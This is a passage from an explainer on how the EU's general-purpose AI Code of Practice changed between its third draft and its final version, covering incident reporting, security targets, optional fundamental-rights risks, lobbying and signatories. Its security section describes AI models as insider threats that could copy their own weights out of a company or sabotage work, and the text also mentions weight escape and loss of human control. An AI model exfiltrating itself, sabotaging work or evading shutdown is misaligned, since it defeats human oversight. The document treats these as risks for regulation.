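- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
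- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity incident involving the model, or the theft or escape of its weights;
- 10 days for grave harm to a person's physical integrity;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

After the initial report, the company sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. For cybersecurity incidents, the deadline for the initial report runs from when the company learns of the incident. For other incidents, it runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, so a slow investigation can delay the report.

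The last item on the list partly offsets the weaker treatment of discrimination. The second draft had told companies to concentrate on incidents that were easier to identify, and its examples left out breaches of fundamental rights. Stakeholders raised concerns about that passage, and the third draft removes it. If H2's bias led recruitment firms to break EU equality law, Halden would have to report the incident even if it had never selected discrimination as a systemic risk. However, the report would come only after people had suffered harm that a risk assessment might have prevented.

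Companies must also keep their incident records for at least 36 months, up from 12, because stakeholders considered 12 months too short. The increase does not apply to Frameworks and Model Reports, which companies need to keep for only 12 months after a model is retired.

### Training and security

The second draft already required companies to assess models during training at milestones fixed in advance, such as every two- to fourfold increase in effective computation. The third draft also allows other kinds of milestone, including a given test score or the moment before a model gets internet access. This is useful because a model can become more dangerous without much additional computation. At each milestone, the company must also consider whether, before the next milestone, the model could reach a risk tier for which the company lacks adequate safeguards. If so, it must have those safeguards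 ready in time.

The third draft also keeps the second draft's security target, RAND's SL3, but changes how companies must meet it. The second draft listed required measures, such as intrusion detection software on all company devices and a specified strength of encryption. Most of these are now examples, because providers and others had found the list too prescriptive. A company can choose different tools if they meet the same target. This should help the Code keep up with new methods of attack, but the AI Office will have to judge whether those tools meet the target instead of only checking that a company has installed particular ones.

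The third draft made the security rules stricter in two ways. The second draft only encouraged companies to aim for SL4 if they expected attacks by states. The third requires them to work towards and implement SL4 if they reasonably foresee attackers as strong as those it is meant to stop. It also treats AI models as possible insider threats, since a model used inside a company could copy its own weights out of the company or sabotage its work. Background checks on staff would not prevent this, so the draft adds sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach.

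## Objections to the third draft and what the final Code did with them

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) cut the commitments on systemic risk from 16 to 10 and the measures from 62 to 32, partly by moving the detailed rules on evaluations into an appendix. It kept the same four mandatory risks, although most of the criticism since March had been about risks missing from that list.

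### Fundamental rights as an "optional" risk

A week after the third draft appeared, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, objected that risks to fundamental rights were now on an "optional" list. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes the drafters' reason for moving them, which was that these risks are "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". CDT went through the laws that the drafters had named and found gaps in all of them:

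- The AI Act's other chapters mostly regulate AI systems, the finished products, and not the models inside them. A product built on a very advanced model can fall outside the high-risk category. If it falls inside, its provider only has to deal with risks that it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by supplying technical information.
- The General Data Protection Regulation covers some models but not others, and data protection authorities decide case by case.
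- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A model developer would have to run one of these as well.
- The Digital Markets Act binds only the companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

The drafters' argument is strongest for products that the Act treats as high-risk, such as recruitment software. A firm that builds H2 into such software must itself manage the risk of discrimination. But the firm cannot retrain H2, and CDT pointed out that the draft did not require a company like Halden to tell the firm how it had checked its training data for bias.

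The drafters also wanted to make compliance easier by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. Sixteen organisations and individuals, including the 5Rights Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, responded in *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They wrote that all but one of those frameworks made no meaningful attempt to address human rights or child sexual abuse material. They also rejected the argument that such risks come from finished products rather than models, because the way a company trains a model can cause them.

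The signatories listed six consequences of the change. Providers would choose risks instead of investigating them, leaving the firms that build on their models to assess the rest. Those firms might not get the information they needed, since a provider could argue that it had nothing to share about a risk it had not selected. External assessors would look only at the selected risks. The Code would also be a poor model for a future technical standard and would depart from the International AI Safety Report, which treats biased outputs and non-consensual intimate images as well-established harms.

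The most prominent protest came from the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, objected that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary". The eight signatories included Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states. They argued that the drafters had confused how a model is classified with which risks its provider must assess. A model's capabilities or reach determine whether it belongs in the Act's most advanced class, but the provider of any model in that class must assess all the systemic risks it may pose, including those to fundamental rights.

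One weakness in this argument is that the Act's own definition of systemic risk requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The letter quotes other parts of the definition but omits that phrase. CDT addressed the requirement more directly by citing research in which larger models understood African American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. If that pattern holds more widely, some discrimination grows with a model's capabilities and could meet even a strict version of the requirement.

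"Entirely voluntary" was also an overstatement, because the third draft required signatories to select foreseeable risks of this kind if they met the condition. CDT described this rule accurately but argued that the condition would encourage companies to avoid considering fundamental rights at all. "Conditional" describes the rule better than "optional", although each company judges for itself whether the condition is met.

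In response to the letter, Marietje Schaake, who chaired one of the working groups, told Fortune that she looked forward to further discussion of the final text (Meyer, 2025, *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*). Benifei had met the AI Office's experts on the day he sent the letter and expected improvements. The European consumer organisation BEUC was less hopeful. In its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), it listed the choice of systemic risks as one of its two main concerns but acknowledged that there was limited scope for substantial changes.

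### The wider list in the final Code

The final Code changed more than BEUC had expected. Under Measure 2.1, a signatory must list the potentially systemic risks that its model could pose. The list must be based on five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and draw on examples such as risks to non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes, and risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The signatory then analyses each risk and decides which ones are systemic. It must also add the four mandatory risks, now called specified systemic risks.

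The final Code did not return discrimination to the mandatory list, and it kept the condition that discrimination is most likely to fail, which is that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Samwald and colleagues made this the first of three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk, all taken from the Act. They also added characteristics that support a broader reading, including whether a risk increases with a model's capabilities or its reach. If the appendix on risks is unclear, signatories should interpret it in good faith, considering how likely and how severe the harm is.

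Given its test results, Halden would have to include discrimination in its initial list of risks under the final Code and describe in the Model Report how it had identified risks of this type. It could still conclude that H2's bias was not specific to advanced capabilities. But if it decided that the risk was systemic, it would have to define measurable tiers for it, unless tiers were unsuitable. The third draft required tiers only for the four mandatory risks.

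The final Code does less to address CDT's complaint that external assessors see only the risks a company has picked. Assessors still have no duty to look for risks the company left out, which leaves that task to the AI Office when it reads the Model Report.

Reactions to the wider list differed. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that Benifei and Michael McNamara, the co-chairs of the Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed the final Code as a compromise but worried about its implementation. The German digital industry association Bitkom complained of new legal uncertainty because risks to fundamental rights and society were poorly defined and there were few established methods for assessing them.

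### Diluted safeguards

Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, described the third draft's safeguards as "considerably diluted from the first draft". She mentioned the narrower range of risks and the apparent weakening of whistleblower protection. She thought the draft largely collected practices companies already followed, so it would help them comply with the Act but do little to raise the standard of safety. She still considered it significant progress, and noted that compliance cost little compared with the computation needed to train such models.

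In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights group WITNESS says it told the Commission in March that the third draft had moved away from making third-party evaluation the default. This complaint was inaccurate, because the third draft had stronger rules on external assessment than the second. CDT welcomed the change.

The final Code restores one of the most important requirements that the third draft had cut. A company must update the Model Report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, based on a full risk assessment that can reuse still-valid parts of earlier assessments. No update is needed if the model has not changed, if the company will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to one that already counts as safe. This largely closes the gap that the third draft had left for a series of small changes. Companies must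 also keep records of serious incidents for five years instead of three.

On other points, the drafters left the weaker rule in place or loosened it further:

- The third draft's narrower duty to publish remains, and a summary is now enough.
- The promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers is now one of seven examples of what indicates a healthy "risk culture".
- The measure on security targets no longer names RAND's SL3. Each company defines the attackers it must be able to stop, including at least insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state.
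- A company no longer has to send the AI Office a separate account of a model's risks early in development. At that stage, only its general Framework is due.

The third draft applied the exemption from external assessment to a model as a whole, but the final Code applies it to one risk at a time. Halden can now skip external evaluators for biological risks, where H2 is no more dangerous than existing models, but still needs them for cyber offence.

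### Evidence of lobbying

Some critics blamed these changes on the industry. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported on a study published on 30 April by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The groups concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules. The US government's mission to the EU had also written to the Commission to oppose the Code. In June, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) described a complaint to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting.

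This is good evidence of pressure and unequal access, especially as model providers had their own workshops with the chairs. It is weaker evidence that lobbying explains the third draft as a whole, because the drafters adopted several of the industry's arguments but also tightened external assessment, which the industry strongly opposed. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) records more mixed views among civil society groups. Some complained that US companies had privileged access, while others praised the openness of the process but found that its speed and technical difficulty kept people out.

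### Whether the four risks are the right ones

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, wanted a shorter mandatory list. Of the four risks, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) accepts only cyber offence as concrete enough to measure and reduce. It objects to the other three for different reasons:

- On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, it cites a study which found that current language models did not pose an immediate biological risk.
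- On harmful manipulation, it sees no convincing evidence that more advanced models play a major part in problems such as online misinformation. It also objects that developers could define both "harmful" and "manipulation" themselves, although their commercial interests might conflict with public health.
- It describes loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard.

Hugging Face was mainly concerned about small and open developers. It argued that without scientific agreement on how to test for these risks, these developers could not prove that they had been careful enough, while large companies could produce results that merely looked relevant. The drafters expected the rules to affect only 5 to 15 companies, but Hugging Face replied that small teams were increasingly building state-of-the-art systems. It suggested moving the disputed risks to the second list at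 least until the Code's next review, in two years.

The claim that the dangers were not yet real is a judgement about the models of early 2025. It may not hold for models released before the next review, and a duty to assess each new model is a way to find out. The claim that there is no agreed way to measure some of these risks is more convincing. METR had the same difficulty when it tried to write a sample tier for manipulation.

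The final Code keeps all four risks but describes two of them differently. Loss of control now means humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is easier to test for than the third draft's "inability to oversee and control". Harmful manipulation now covers distorting people's beliefs as well as their behaviour, and its possible effects again include harm to democratic processes. The entry no longer refers to the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, which had given the third draft its low threshold for this risk.

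Hugging Face wanted smaller companies to be exempt from the requirements on these risks. The final Code doesn't exempt them, but it lets them give less detail in their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for support with external evaluations.

### Industry's requests

Other companies and trade associations thought the third draft was still too demanding. Twelve European digital associations called it "encouraging" but "still insufficient", according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. A five-page paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, is more detailed. It has no named author, but Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) lists it as a submission by Microsoft's German subsidiary, which sent it to the economics ministry on 8 April 2025.

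| Microsoft's request | Final Code |
|---|---|
| Make external assessment voluntary | Still required, with exemptions for similarly safe models and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator |
| Take harmful manipulation off the mandatory list | Still on the list |
| Drop the early report on a model in development | Dropped |
| Stop requiring reports of near misses | Data on near misses needed only as part of a report on a serious incident |
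| Test only in languages that the provider says the model supports | No mention of languages in the rules on evaluations |
| Merge overlapping commitments | 10 commitments instead of 16 |

Microsoft opposed compulsory external assessment, arguing mainly that Recital 114 of the Act allows either internal or external testing. It also said there were few qualified assessors and no established standards for judging them. The final Code keeps the third draft's exception for companies that search early and find no suitable assessor.

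*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* reasons about manipulation much as the drafters had reasoned about fundamental rights. It argues that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and depends heavily on how a company deploys the model, and that the Act's ban on manipulative techniques already covers it. The drafters accepted this kind of argument for discrimination but not for manipulation. Both decisions may be defensible, but the existence of other laws can't fully explain the short list.

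The table cannot show that Microsoft caused any of these changes, since other companies may have made the same requests. The changes also did not satisfy the whole industry. On the day the final Code appeared, CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), a statement from a technology trade association, said the Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers".

### Signatories and enforcement

Microsoft signed the Code anyway. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have released powerful open-weight models, are not on the list, but the Act still applies to their models in the EU.

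The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is adequate. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models were due to begin in August 2026, a year after the rules themselves took effect. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

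The signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. Their approaches could differ because the Code leaves each company to decide which further risks are specific to high-impact capabilities and where to set its risk tiers. If two companies reach opposite conclusions about similar models, the AI Office will have to decide whether to accept both.

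The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and could then add discrimination to the mandatory list or remove one of the four risks. But an update does not automatically bind existing signatories. The European Commission will invite them to sign the new version, and a company that considers it too strict can refuse.
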